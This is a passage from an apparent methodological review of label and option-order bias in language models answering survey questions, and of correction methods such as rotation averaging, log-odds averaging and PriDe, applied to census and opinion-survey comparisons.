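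| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

At first sight, 0.328 suggests that opinion answers depend almost entirely on the letter or the position. But the meaning of this number depends on whether the researchers compared letters or the options behind them. Suppose they rotate four options so that each one stands once at every letter, and then score two imaginary models:

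| Model | Consistency if letters are compared | Consistency if contents are compared |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the same content | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always chooses the same letter | 1 | 0.25 |

A score near the floor is evidence of letter-driven answers only if the researchers compared the content of the chosen options rather than their letters. Otherwise, a model with perfectly firm opinions would get the same low score. Kamal and colleagues report converting replacement labels, such as numbers and symbols, back to the original options. For shuffled options, they mention only tracking the correct answer where one existed, and they describe no conversion for opinion items.

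The factual questions can be used to check whether the researchers compared the contents of the answers. If they did, a model cannot choose the correct option more often than it chooses its most common answer, so average consistency cannot be lower than average accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 would then mean that the models got at most 48.5% of the shuffled factual questions right.

That would be a poor result, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023 scored between 56% and 70% on MMLU wherever Alzahrani and colleagues put the correct answer. Kamal and colleagues may have used weak models, as they do not give the versions or sizes. The low score would be easier to explain if they compared the letters the models chose, because a model that knows the answer has to change its letter whenever the correct option moves.

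The opinion score is also hard to reconcile with the results of Rupprecht's group. In their tests, a Mistral model gave identical answers to 68% of the World Values Survey questions after the options were reversed, yet Kamal and colleagues report that option order produced some of Mistral's lowest scores on the same survey. The two groups may have used different Mistral versions, and rotation moves options that a reversal leaves near the middle, but the contrast is large.

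If the scores do compare letters, they mean almost the opposite. The lower score for opinion questions would show that the models changed letters more often, as they should when they follow the content. Qwen, which the paper presents as the most robust family, might just have kept choosing the same letters. The number of options also affects the floor, so the gap between 0.485 and 0.328 may not come from the difference between facts and opinions. The 0.328 is therefore poor evidence that option letters determine a model's answers to opinion questions.

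The scores for different labels are more informative because the researchers did convert those answers. When the options stayed in the same order but were labeled with numbers, Roman numerals or symbols, about 23% of the answers to opinion questions differed from the model's most common answer, compared with about 11% when the instruction was paraphrased. Changing the labels also affected answers to factual questions more than paraphrasing did. These results still call for some caution, because the test statistics the paper reports for each dataset are identical to those it lists for Gemma alone.

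### First option or last?

A model can prefer both "A" and the last option, because the two preferences are measured differently. A-bias compares the share of "A" with an equal share, whereas reversing the scale compares the first place with the last. Suppose a model has no preference for content and gives the four places in a list 30%, 15%, 15% and 40% of its probability. Its A-bias is 0.05, because 30% is 5 percentage points above an equal share of 25%. It also shows recency, because an option gains 10 percentage points when it moves from first to last.

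With two options this is impossible, because a preference for the first is a preference against the last. It is also no help with the small base models that answered "A" almost every time. For these cases, the explanation has to lie in the models or in the way researchers questioned them. The studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study | Models | Labels | Source of the answer | Favoured option |
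|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Base and tuned, up to GPT-4 | Letters | First-token probabilities | "A", at the top |
| Rupprecht and colleagues | Nine tuned models | Numbers | Written reply | Last |
| Williams and colleagues | Phi-3-mini and OpinionGPT | Numbers | Written reply | Later ones |
| Khan and colleagues | Five large tuned models | Numbers | Written reply | Not reported |

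Differences in labels cannot by themselves explain why the newer models prefer later options. Both studies that found this preference labelled the options with numbers. Models may choose "A" partly because it is a common first word of English sentences, an advantage the number 1 lacks. But using numbers would remove only that advantage and leave any preference for position, which in the small base models favoured the first option.

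The readout method could also contribute. A first-token readout cannot tell the article "A" from option A, but a program that searches the finished reply for a valid label can avoid this mistake. The two methods should differ little for models that follow an instruction to give only the label, and more for base models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found about as much A-bias in instruction-tuned models as in base models. Preferences also vary between closely related models, as they did among the Llama 2 models on MMLU. Yet all nine models in Rupprecht's study, which came from six developers, were biased in the same direction. This suggests that the cause was something the interviews shared, such as the numbered labels, the ordered scales or the wording of the prompt.

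For the census questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over many orders, so each option appeared equally often in each place. Reversing an ordered scale swaps the two ends but leaves the middle option of an odd-numbered scale where it was, so it cannot detect a preference for the middle. If the numbers stay in place when the options are reversed, it also cannot separate a preference for the last place from a preference for the highest number.

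Earlier evidence on tuned models does not resolve the disagreement. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues reversed the options of 271 questions from the American Trends Panel. They tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, labeling the options with letters and sampling 50 answers to each version. For each question, they calculated how often a model chose the original first option when it came last, minus how often it chose that option when it came first.

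A positive result on this measure means recency, but the paper treats positive results as human-like while describing the human tendency in written surveys as primacy. The printed formula therefore contradicts the interpretation, so the sign doesn't reliably show what the models preferred. The paper examined five response biases, including option order. No model reproduced the human pattern across all five, and human-likeness did not steadily rise or fall with model size.

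An experiment could separate these explanations by asking the same models the same questions with lettered and with numbered options. It would move the labels independently of the options and record both the first-token probabilities and the written reply. If the preference moved from the first option to the last when numbers replaced letters, the labels would be responsible. If the preference differed between the first-token probabilities and the written reply, the conflict between studies would come partly from how researchers extract an answer. None of these studies combines all three comparisons, so a preference for the last option is well documented for numbered scales in particular models, but not as a general property of instruction tuning.

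## Correcting for labels and order, and what the correction can hide

A researcher who knows that a model favours "A", or the last line of a list, can ask the question in many orders and average the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the result the adjusted response. They shuffle the options, read the probability of each letter, and assign it to the option that carries the letter in that prompt. An option's adjusted probability is its average over all N orders:

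adjusted probability of an option = (1/N) × Σ P(the letter it carries in order n)

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when "A" stands for democracy and 0.8 when it stands for the economy, with "B" as the other option. Democracy gets 0.9 under the first labeling and 0.2 under the second, so its adjusted probability is the average, 0.55. The average probability of "A" is 0.85, which is 0.35 above the 0.5 expected without label bias, so the A-bias is 0.35.

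The procedure also works with written replies if the researcher counts how often the model chooses each option. Ok and colleagues include a variant in which the option that wins in the most orders becomes the model's only answer. This variant suits exams better than surveys because it discards the spread of the answers. If a model always picks "A", every option wins equally often and the tie-breaking rule determines the result.

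### All orders, rotations or a simple reversal

A question with k options has k! possible orders, so running all of them quickly becomes impractical as k grows. Researchers can instead rotate the list, moving the first option to the end each time, which takes k prompts, or use only the original list and its reverse.

| Options | All orders | Rotations | Original and reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
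| 4 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 720 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 2 |

Rotation removes a pure position bias as completely as the full set of orderings does. Suppose a model ignores content and gives the first position probability b₁, the second b₂, and so on. Each option appears in every position equally often, so its probability averages (b₁ + … + bₖ)/k, which is 1/k. A model that always picks the first option therefore has a uniform adjusted response, with a normalised entropy of 1, even though each of its answers has an entropy of 0.

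Rotation leaves the options next to the same neighbours in most prompts. Zheng and colleagues tried other sets of k orders that also paired every option with every letter once, and these removed about as much bias as rotation. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which covers a method of reading decisions from option probabilities, notes that the result of a rotation can also depend on the starting order. AnyJev sorts the options by their text first, so the same options produce the same prompts however they were listed. This makes the result reproducible but doesn't vary the neighbours.

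Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, add the reversed list to the four rotations to vary which options follow one another. They use these five orders to train a model. The set would be unbalanced for averaging survey answers, because the last option of the original list comes first in two of the five prompts. A model that always picks the first option would give that last option 40% and the others 20% each. Adding all four rotations of the reversed list restores the balance but requires eight prompts.

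Researchers who use written replies must also choose between trying more orders and repeating the same prompt more often. *GYROval* cites an experiment with language models as judges that compared the two at equal cost. Using part of the budget for swapped orders raised agreement from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. These gains are modest, but the choice is easier with a first-token readout because repeating a prompt adds nothing.

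Reversing the option order takes the least computation of the correction schemes, but it is also the least complete. On a five-point scale, a model that always picks the first option chooses "Agree strongly" from the original list and "Disagree strongly" from the reversed one. Its averaged answer is split evenly between the two extremes, with a normalised entropy of log 2 / log 5, or 0.43, which looks like a polarised public. If the researcher reports only the mean position on the scale, the same model looks moderate, although it never chose the middle. A model that always picks the third option appears to hold a firm neutral view, because reversal leaves that option in the same place.

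A more stable answer is not necessarily a better one. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises findings by Ok and colleagues that averaging each order with its reverse mainly makes the model's choice change on fewer questions, partly because the model settles on the same wrong option in both cases. Survey questions have no answer key that we could use to detect this.

### Shuffling an ordered scale

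The census questions mostly list categories, such as types of health insurance, which are just as easy to read in any order. Opinion questions often use a scale, which is harder to read when shuffled, as in "Neutral", "Disagree strongly", "Agree", "Agree strongly", "Disagree". Pollsters avoid shuffling scales and only reverse them.

Only two of the 120 possible orders of a five-point scale run steadily from one end to the other, so more than 98% of a fully shuffled average comes from scrambled scales that pollsters would not print. Rotation is only a little better, because four of its five lists put "Agree strongly" directly below "Disagree strongly". If the adjusted response to such a question is nearly even, the model may have no leaning, or it may have one that it expresses less clearly when the scale is out of order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied full randomisation to the opinion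 surveys too, so this ambiguity affects their opinion results more than their census results.

One experiment suggests that scrambling a scale can do little harm. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write arguments for assigned stances on 112 debate topics. In a second call, the model read each argument and picked its stance from a five-point scale. It gave the assigned stance an average probability of 0.570 with the scale in its usual order, 0.584 with the scale reversed and 0.569 averaged over five random shuffles.

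But the argument in the prompt largely determines the answer in this task, and a survey question has no such argument. The score also counts only matches, so the model's errors could have shifted along the scale without changing the score. The result shows that a capable model can find the right option on a scrambled scale when it has strong grounds for choosing it, but not whether a weak leaning would survive the scrambling.

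### How averaging can hide a preference

Even with two unordered options shown in every possible order, the plain average can hide a model's preference because of how probabilities behave near 0 and 1. The results in the following example are calculated from invented numbers.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so even odds correspond to 0. Suppose the content of a question favours option X over option Y by log-odds of 1, which alone would give X a probability of 0.73. Suppose also that the label "A" adds 4 to the log-odds of whichever option carries it. When X is labelled "A", its log-odds are 1 + 4 = 5 and its probability is 0.993. When X is labelled "B", Y gets the bonus, so the log-odds of X are 1 − 4 = −3 and its probability is 0.047. The average of the two probabilities is 0.52, which looks like no preference.

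Averaging the log-odds before converting them back gives (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and hence 0.73. The preference was there in both prompts. In the first it had almost no room to show, because the label alone would have taken X to 0.982. With the content preference held at 1, the plain average depends on the strength of the label:

| Label effect | X labelled "A" | X labelled "B" | Plain average | Normalised entropy of the average |
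|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.720 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0.520 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.503 | 1.00 |

A weak label effect barely reduces the average's lead over 0.5. Once the effect is strong, each further unit shrinks that lead by a factor of about 2.7. The lead never changes sign in this example, so the plain average still favors the right option, but the lead can become too small to notice. An average near 0.5 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has no preference.

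The plain average still correctly measures how often the model would choose X if each respondent in a simulated poll saw a random order. It is misleading only as an estimate of how strongly the content favours X.

Averaging also raises entropy, because the entropy of an average distribution is never lower than the average entropy of the distributions that went into it. In the example with a label effect of 4, the two answers have normalised entropies of 0.06 and 0.28, while their average has 1.00. Zheng and colleagues observed flatter distributions when they averaged over rotations. They suggested that combining several orders works like consulting several experts and leads to more deliberate predictions, but the arithmetic alone would flatten the distributions.

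The gap between the two entropies measures how much the answer depends on the order. It is 0.83 with a label effect of 4 and 0.03 with an effect of 0.5. If the adjusted response is even and the gap is small, the individual answers must have been close to even too, which is good evidence that the model has little preference. If the gap is large, the evenness may come from a label effect that outweighed the content. A-bias can reveal the same problem. It is 0.47 out of a possible 0.5 with the strong label effect and 0.10 with the weak one.

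Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the adjusted answers of base models are close to uniform. The small base models gave the same letter almost every time, so the plain average could not have revealed any moderate preference they had.

### Published accounts of the problem

The clearest published warnings come from research on models that compare two texts. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which tested whether models prefer text written by other models, swapped the order of every pair but noted that this can still understate a preference. Suppose a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content and chooses the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. The observed preference is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%, although the true preference could be as high as 90%. GPT-4 chose the first item in about 75% of the product comparisons. The paper did not adjust its results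 for this effect because only a few models had a strong order bias.

This account assumes that the model ignores content in some cases and is unbiased in the rest, whereas the log-odds account assumes that bias and content both affect every answer. Both can fit the same data perfectly. Applied to the probabilities 0.993 and 0.047, the first account implies that the model picks "A" automatically about 95% of the time and otherwise chooses X with probability 0.88. The plain average gives 0.52 and the log-odds average 0.73. With two options and two orders, the answers can't establish which account is right, so any corrected figure rests partly on an assumption.

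*DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting position bias in models that judge pairs of replies, uses the log-odds version and shows that the corrected log-odds are the mean of the log-odds from the two orders. Averaging the probabilities instead preserves which reply ranks higher but distorts the distance between them, roughly as shrinking all the differences would. The *AnyJev Technical Report* makes the same point for longer lists. If an option's score is the sum of a content term and a position term, rotation gives every option the same total of position terms, which averaging logarithms cancels exactly and averaging probabilities does not.

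In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a regularity found in human polls. When people answer two yes-or-no questions, the chance that they say yes to one and no to the other stays about the same whichever question comes first. The model's answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of the 18 question pairs, meaning that more than half of the readings for a pair put over 99% probability on one option. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent changed many individual answers, but 7 of the 8 pairs tested this way stayed nearly deterministic.

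For the 13 pairs with lettered answers, Kang ran both assignments of "A" and "B" and averaged the results. In one pair, the statistic under test was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, giving an average of +0.18 that is far from both results. Kang concludes that researchers should check whether the answers are spread out enough before treating token probabilities as a distribution of survey responses. The study covers a single small model. A nearly certain answer can also reflect a firm preference, and swapping the labels helps to distinguish that from label bias.

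A model's knowledge can also mask its bias. *Bits or permutations?* cites Tamba's test of four commercial models, which detected position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models knew too many of the answers for the bias to show.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) instead proposes that "always pick A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, so averaging to 50–50 recovers the true state rather than hiding it. It reports as evidence that averaging over both orders makes the choices of many models fit much better with a utility model, which gives every outcome a value and predicts choices from the differences. But averaging would also improve the fit under the rival account, because it removes a constant push towards one letter. On either account, the content preference is weak compared with the pull of the label, but so is a preference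 of 73 to 27 (about 1 in log-odds) when the label is worth 4.

### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues developed a correction named PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation, which treats the label preference as something to measure and divide out. It assumes that a model's observed probability for a label is a product, rescaled so that the labels sum to one:

observed(label) ∝ prior(label) × debiased(content behind the label)

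The prior is the model's preference for a label, apart from the content of the option it marks. To estimate it, PriDe takes the logarithm of each label's probability, averages it over all rotations, and converts the averages back into probabilities. Every option appears with every label across the rotations, so the content terms add the same constant to each label's average and cancel in the conversion.

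In the example with a label effect of 4, the log-odds of "A" are 5 when it stands for X and 3 when it stands for Y. Their average is 4, which gives a prior of 0.982 for "A" and 0.018 for "B". Dividing the first answer by this prior gives 0.993/0.982 = 1.01 for X and 0.007/0.018 = 0.37 for Y (calculated from unrounded figures). Rescaling the two values to sum to 1 gives 0.73 for X. The second answer also gives 0.73, so PriDe recovers the preference that the plain average reduced to 0.52.

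The method appealed to Zheng and colleagues mainly because it needs few prompts. They estimate the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and apply the average to the rest, so the model answers each remaining question only once. For four-option questions, this averages 1.15 prompts per question instead of 4. Estimates from 2% and 20% of the questions were similar, and priors from one subject area worked reasonably well in another, though accuracy dropped slightly when the areas were very different.

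The published procedure divides by the prior only for the questions outside the sample used to estimate it. It scores the sample with the plain average, so a strong label effect still hides the preferences in those answers. A prior estimated on other questions also may not fit a survey. Suppose X is labelled "A" with log-odds of 5, and the true label effect is 4. If the prior implies an effect of 5, the corrected answer is exactly even, and if it implies 3, the corrected probability of X is 0.88. A prior from a physics exam could easily be off by that much for a question about immigration, so survey researchers would do better to estimate it on the same questionnaire, or on each question separately.

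The correction also assumes that label and content effects are separable, meaning that a label has the same effect whichever option it marks, and the order of the options does not change how attractive each one is. This could fail if an option seems more attractive beside a much worse one, or if the model reads a scale differently when it is scrambled. With two options, swapping them cannot test the assumption, because the two observed log-odds are just enough to determine one content effect and one label effect. Four options in four rotations give twelve independent log-odds for six unknowns, so the researcher can check whether a single set of effects fits them all.

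PriDe doesn't solve this for ordered scales either, because its derivation requires the rotations or the full set of orders. Averaging the log-probabilities from a scale and its reverse cancels a position effect that rises by equal steps down the list, but not a bias towards the first position alone. If the label "A" adds 4 to an option's logit on a five-point scale and the content is neutral, each end of the scale still gets 42% of the probability after averaging.

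### Calibration, unlabelled options and retraining

Contextual calibration estimates the label preference from a prompt without meaningful content and divides the answer probabilities by it. This takes little compute, but the preference may differ on real questions. Batch calibration uses real questions and divides by the average probability of each letter. Because it averages probabilities instead of their logarithms, it underestimates a strong label effect. In the running example, it gives X a probability of 0.80 when X is labelled "A" and 0.64 when X is labelled "B", so the answer still depends on the order, though much less than before.

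Removing the letters leaves any preference for position in place, and it also changes the task. *GYROval* reports that accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when researchers scored the option texts instead of the letters. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order, their measure of its bias on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

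Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever the order of the options. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) has a student model learn from a debiased teacher. If the teacher's answers are plain averages, the student will also learn their flattened preferences. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues reward a model for choosing the correct content and for agreeing with its own most frequent choice across five orders. On a short version of MMLU, this raised the consistency of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 68.9% to 81.9%, while PriDe reached 69.5%. The trained model still depended on order. On a test of judging replies, its consistency was 79.0% when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed.

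For surveys, such training has a more basic drawback. The reward penalises ties between options, so a model without a preference would learn to favour one option, and the researcher would then measure an opinion that the training had helped to create.

The remedies also differ in the access to a model that they require:

| Method | Prompts per question with k options | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
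| Plain average over rotations | k | Written replies are enough |
| Average of log-odds over rotations | k | Label probabilities |
| PriDe | Slightly more than 1 | Label probabilities |
| Contextual calibration | 1, plus a few without content | Label probabilities |
| Removing the labels | 1, or k when scoring each text | Written replies, or probabilities of whole texts |
| Training for consistency | 1 after training | The model's parameters |

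Commercial providers rarely disclose the probabilities of all the labels, so *GYROval* describes shuffling as the only workable remedy for models that return text alone. Researchers can estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 replies per prompt from GPT-3.5, but the estimate is least reliable when the label effect is strongest. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.993, about half of all samples of 100 replies will contain only that answer. The estimated probability of every other answer is then zero, and its logarithm is undefined.

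Incomplete lists of probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose a missing letter has a true probability of 0.00001 and the researcher fills in 0.001. The plain average over two orders changes by only about 0.0005, but the average log-odds change by 2.3, more than twice the preference in the example. The plain average may therefore be the only correction available when researchers can see only the text of a strongly biased model's answers. In that case, an even result is weak evidence of what the model prefers.

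## What remains after correction

After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over answer orders, the base models split their answers almost evenly among the options on all 25 census questions. Normalised entropy was about 1 for every question and every base model, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters.

After the correction, the models split their answers as evenly on births in the past twelve months as on sex, although nearly everyone in the census answers "No" to the question about births. The models differed from one another before the correction, but mostly because of label and position bias.

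However, entropy stays close to its maximum even when the answers are somewhat uneven. On a two-option question, a 55–45 split, which would be a clear result in a poll of people, has a normalised entropy of 0.993. On a four-option question, a model that gives one option 40% and the other three 20% each still reaches 0.96. An entropy of about 1 therefore rules out a firm answer to any of the questions, but not a slight leaning.

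### Instruction-tuned models and the census

After the correction, the entropy of the instruction-tuned models' answers still varied much more from question to question than that of the base models' answers. The tuned models had about as much A-bias as the base models, so a difference in label bias is unlikely to explain this. Further training seems to have made the answers depend more on the content of the questions. Even so, the tuned models' answers were more evenly spread than people's answers in the census.

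More variation does not mean more accuracy, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. The researchers therefore calculated the KL divergence from each model's adjusted response to the whole census, to each of the 50 states, and to the uniform baseline, and averaged it over the 25 questions. On average, every model was closer to the uniform baseline than to the country or to any state.

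For base models, the finding that corrected answers are closer to uniform than to the census follows almost directly from their entropy. The same result was not guaranteed for tuned models, but the researchers found no consistent sign that tuning moved answers towards the census. Tuning seemed to clearly reduce the distance only in the larger models. GPT-4 came closest to people, with answers nearer to the census than to uniform on 6 of the 25 questions.

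Six out of 25 is a low score, but a model can fail this comparison while leaning strongly in the right direction. Suppose 90% of people answer "No" and the model gives "No" a probability of 70%. Its divergence is 0.22 bits from the people and 0.12 bits from the uniform baseline, so it counts as closer to uniform. The two divergences are equal when

Σ rᵢ log(uᵢ/cᵢ) = 0

where r is the model's answer, u the uniform baseline and c the census. For questions with two options, solving this equation gives the probability that a model must exceed to count as closer to people:

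| People who give the majority answer | Probability the model must give it |
|---|---|
| 60% | more than 55% |
| 75% | more than 63% |
| 90% | more than 73% |
| 99% | more than 85% |

A confident mistake also counts as closer to uniform. If a model puts all its probability on one of k options, which a share c of people choose, its divergence is log(1/c) from people's answers and log k from the uniform baseline. It is closer to uniform whenever c is below 1/k, even though its answer is as uneven as possible. GPT-4's other 19 answers could therefore include cautious answers in the right direction, nearly even answers, and confident answers that few people give. Confident mistakes were probably the least common of these, because the tuned models' entropy was high overall.

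All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-4's result describes that generation. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested newer base models answering in free text. The models' answers were closer to people's answers than an even split across the options was in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 by a measure that ignored the order of the options.

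### Opinion surveys

Census questions are about facts, but most researchers who survey language models are interested in opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on about 1,500 questions from the American Trends Panel and about 2,300 from the Global Attitudes and World Values surveys. They compared the models with 60 U.S. demographic groups and 60 national populations, using the similarity scores from the studies that introduced these question sets.

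Every model tested was again closer to the uniform baseline than to any of the countries or American groups. This is good evidence that the evenly spread answers do not depend on the census questions.

The researchers left OpenAI's models out of the opinion-survey replications because of the cost, so the results do not cover GPT-4, whose census answers had been closest to people's. Many opinion questions use ordered scales, and shuffling a scale may itself weaken a model's preference. The replications show that openly available models of the time spread their answers almost evenly across the options under this procedure, but are weaker evidence about the best commercial models.

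A separate study provides a check on the result with a different measure. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) prompted base models to answer roughly 500 OpinionQA questions as members of 22 American groups. They measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and the real group's. The uniform baseline scored 0.178. Random samples of the real respondents scored 0.031, which is about as low as a model could be expected to go.

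They described the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier question, as a first-person statement such as "I currently reside in the South", or in an instruction to answer as if the model belonged to the group. Lower figures are better:

| Model | Earlier question | First-person statement | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
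| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.162 | 0.158 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.209 |

With the best prompt, the smaller Llama 2 model covered about 3% of the distance from the uniform baseline to the human samples, and Llama 3 covered 27%. Both Llama 2 models did worse than the uniform baseline with the other two prompts, and Llama 3 did worse than the baseline with the instruction.

These figures are consistent with the earlier finding for Llama 2 but only partly so for Llama 3, whose answers contained some information about the groups. The comparison is inexact because Suh and colleagues told the models whose views to predict. They also read the letters' probabilities directly, so label bias may account for part of the remaining distance.

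### Eight ways of asking

The even answers could also be a product of one particular prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the census experiments with eight other versions, again only on models with publicly available weights:

- Two versions said that the question came from the American Community Survey.
- One asked the model to answer as if it lived in an American household.
- One changed the questions to the second person, as in "What is your sex?"
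- Two told the model to read the question carefully and select one option, and one of these included a made-up sample answer, "C".
- One used the chat format of Durmus and colleagues, in which the assistant's reply has already begun and only the choice is missing.
- One used an interview format, with a line for the interviewer and a line for the respondent.

Results from other prompts were very consistent with those from the original, so they are unlikely to be an accident of its wording. Averaging over shuffled options also contributes to this consistency. For instance, a sample answer of "C" can draw a model towards "C", but when the researchers shuffle the options, that pull falls on every option equally often and largely disappears from the adjusted response. Different prompts can therefore produce quite different raw answers and still give the same flat average.

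Suh and colleagues' results are a reason for some caution here, because changing how the prompt described the group moved Llama 3 from 0.138 to 0.209, across the uniform baseline. The eight census prompts varied the setting and the format, and only one described the respondent even roughly. They are a good test of whether small changes in wording matter, but they provide limited evidence on the effect of describing the respondent better.

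### Whether averaging produced the even answers

A label effect strong enough to mask the models' preferences could in principle explain the base models' flat results, but how plausible this is depends on their size.

Label bias hiding a preference is a poor explanation for the large base models' near-even answers. Their label bias was weaker than the small models'. More importantly, their answers were often close to even before any averaging, when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked the questions once in the Census Bureau's order. A label effect strong enough to hide a preference would have pushed those answers towards a single letter.

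An even answer in one order could still result from a preference and a label bias that happen to cancel. Suppose a model leans towards "Female" by log-odds of 1, and the label "A" adds the same amount to whichever option carries it. In the standard order, "A. Male" and "B. Female" are equally likely. In the reverse order, both effects favour "A. Female", which gets a probability of 0.88. The adjusted probability of "Female" is then 0.69, with a normalised entropy of 0.89, so the correction would reveal the preference. The same coincidence would also have to recur on many unrelated questions.

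The even result is uninformative for the small base models, which gave the same letter almost every time. They may have had moderate preferences that the average hid, or, as the researchers suggest, they may have been unable to answer lettered questions at all.

The boundary between the two groups is not sharp. With two options and a preference of 73 to 27, an A-bias of 0.19 gives an adjusted entropy of 0.89, which is visibly below 1. An A-bias of 0.34 raises it to 0.96, which is easy to mistake for no preference. Both figures assume that label and content effects add up in log-odds. Researchers can read the probability of every letter in the openly available models, so for those models they could tell whether a preference exists by averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities.

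Averaging may also have flattened the tuned models' answers. Their bias toward the label A was similar to that of the base models, so their underlying preferences could be stronger than the adjusted responses suggest. If so, the variation between questions that remained in the tuned models understates how much their answers depend on content, and the correction might account for part of their distance from the census. Their true preferences are not necessarily closer to the census, because a stronger preference can also be further from it.

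### Questions about an unknown person

The prompt doesn't describe a person, so "What is this person's sex?" has no right answer. The flat results might therefore reflect a poor choice of questions more than a weakness of the models.

This objection is convincing for the question about sex but much less so for the one about births. Someone who knows nothing about a person should still expect them to answer "No" to the births question, because nearly everyone does. Without information about an individual, it is reasonable to fall back on the population shares, which are often far from even in the census. A model that had learned these shares and used them would give an even answer about sex and a lopsided one about births. The adjusted base models gave even answers to both.

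But a model can use the population's shares only if it can identify which population the question is about. Three of the eight prompt variants gave a strong hint by naming the American Community Survey or an American household. A fourth asked about "your sex" instead of an unknown third person's. None of the four changed the overall result.

Another reply is that the models' answers were also closer to uniform than to any human group on the opinion surveys. These surveys ask for the respondent's own view, for example on whether employers should favour people of their own country, so the model does not have to guess the characteristics of an unnamed person.

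This reply is incomplete, because an opinion survey gives a base model no more information about who is answering than the census gives about "this person". The opinion surveys therefore show that the result is not limited to demographic questions, but they do not show how the models would answer if the prompt described the respondent.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) gave models such descriptions, using prediction tasks built from individual answers to the same census survey, and read the models' probabilities for multiple-choice options. Base models consistently overestimated how uncertain the outcomes were, so they spread probability too evenly across the options despite having a description of a person. Instruction-tuned models were overconfident. A lack of context therefore does not fully explain the base models' high entropy. It may explain more of the tuned models',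 since they gave much more decided answers when given a description.

The amount of context also matters for newer models. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, used two surveys, one on automated cars and one on light electric vehicles. They gave three newer models about 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers to a survey and had them predict the rest. In both surveys, the predictions agreed better with the person's real answers when the models had 50% of the answers than when they had 20%.

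Given 20% of the answers to the survey on light electric vehicles, the models did no better than a simple method that copies the known answer with the most similar wording. This partly supports the objection, because it shows how much a prediction can depend on information missing from a bare census question. It does not explain why a model without that information should ignore the population's shares.

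### Telling completed questionnaires apart

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also had the models fill in the whole census questionnaire in order, instead of answering each question separately. They drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities and gave the model a summary of its own earlier answers in the next prompt.

Each openly available model completed the form 100,000 times, and GPT-4 completed it 500 times because of the cost. The researchers mixed these forms with an equal number of real census records and trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, to tell the two apart. If the model's forms looked like real ones, the classifier's accuracy would be about 50%, no better than chance.

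Accuracy was at least 97% for all models with up to 70 billion parameters and 92% for GPT-4. It exceeded 90% for every model with or without correction for answer order. Changing how the prompt presented the earlier answers made little difference.

From this, the paper concludes that the total variation distance between model and census data is above 0.9. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

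The stated accuracy supports only a lower figure. Let F be the set of completed forms that the classifier attributes to the model. With equal numbers of model and human forms,

accuracy = ½ P(F | model) + ½ [1 − P(F | human)]
= ½ + ½ [P(F | model) − P(F | human)]

The difference in the last bracket cannot exceed the total variation distance, TV, so

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the same inequality. According to *Mimic and Classify* (2018), the best possible classifier reaches the bound exactly. An accuracy of 90% implies a distance of at least 0.8. The classifier would need an accuracy of 95% to establish a distance of at least 0.9.

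| Completed forms | Classifier accuracy | Lower bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Census, GPT-4 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Census, models up to 70 billion parameters | at least 97% | 0.94 |

The paper's figure is correct for the openly available models but too high for GPT-4. The error barely affects the conclusion, because 0.84 is still a very large distance and the true distance may be larger than this bound.

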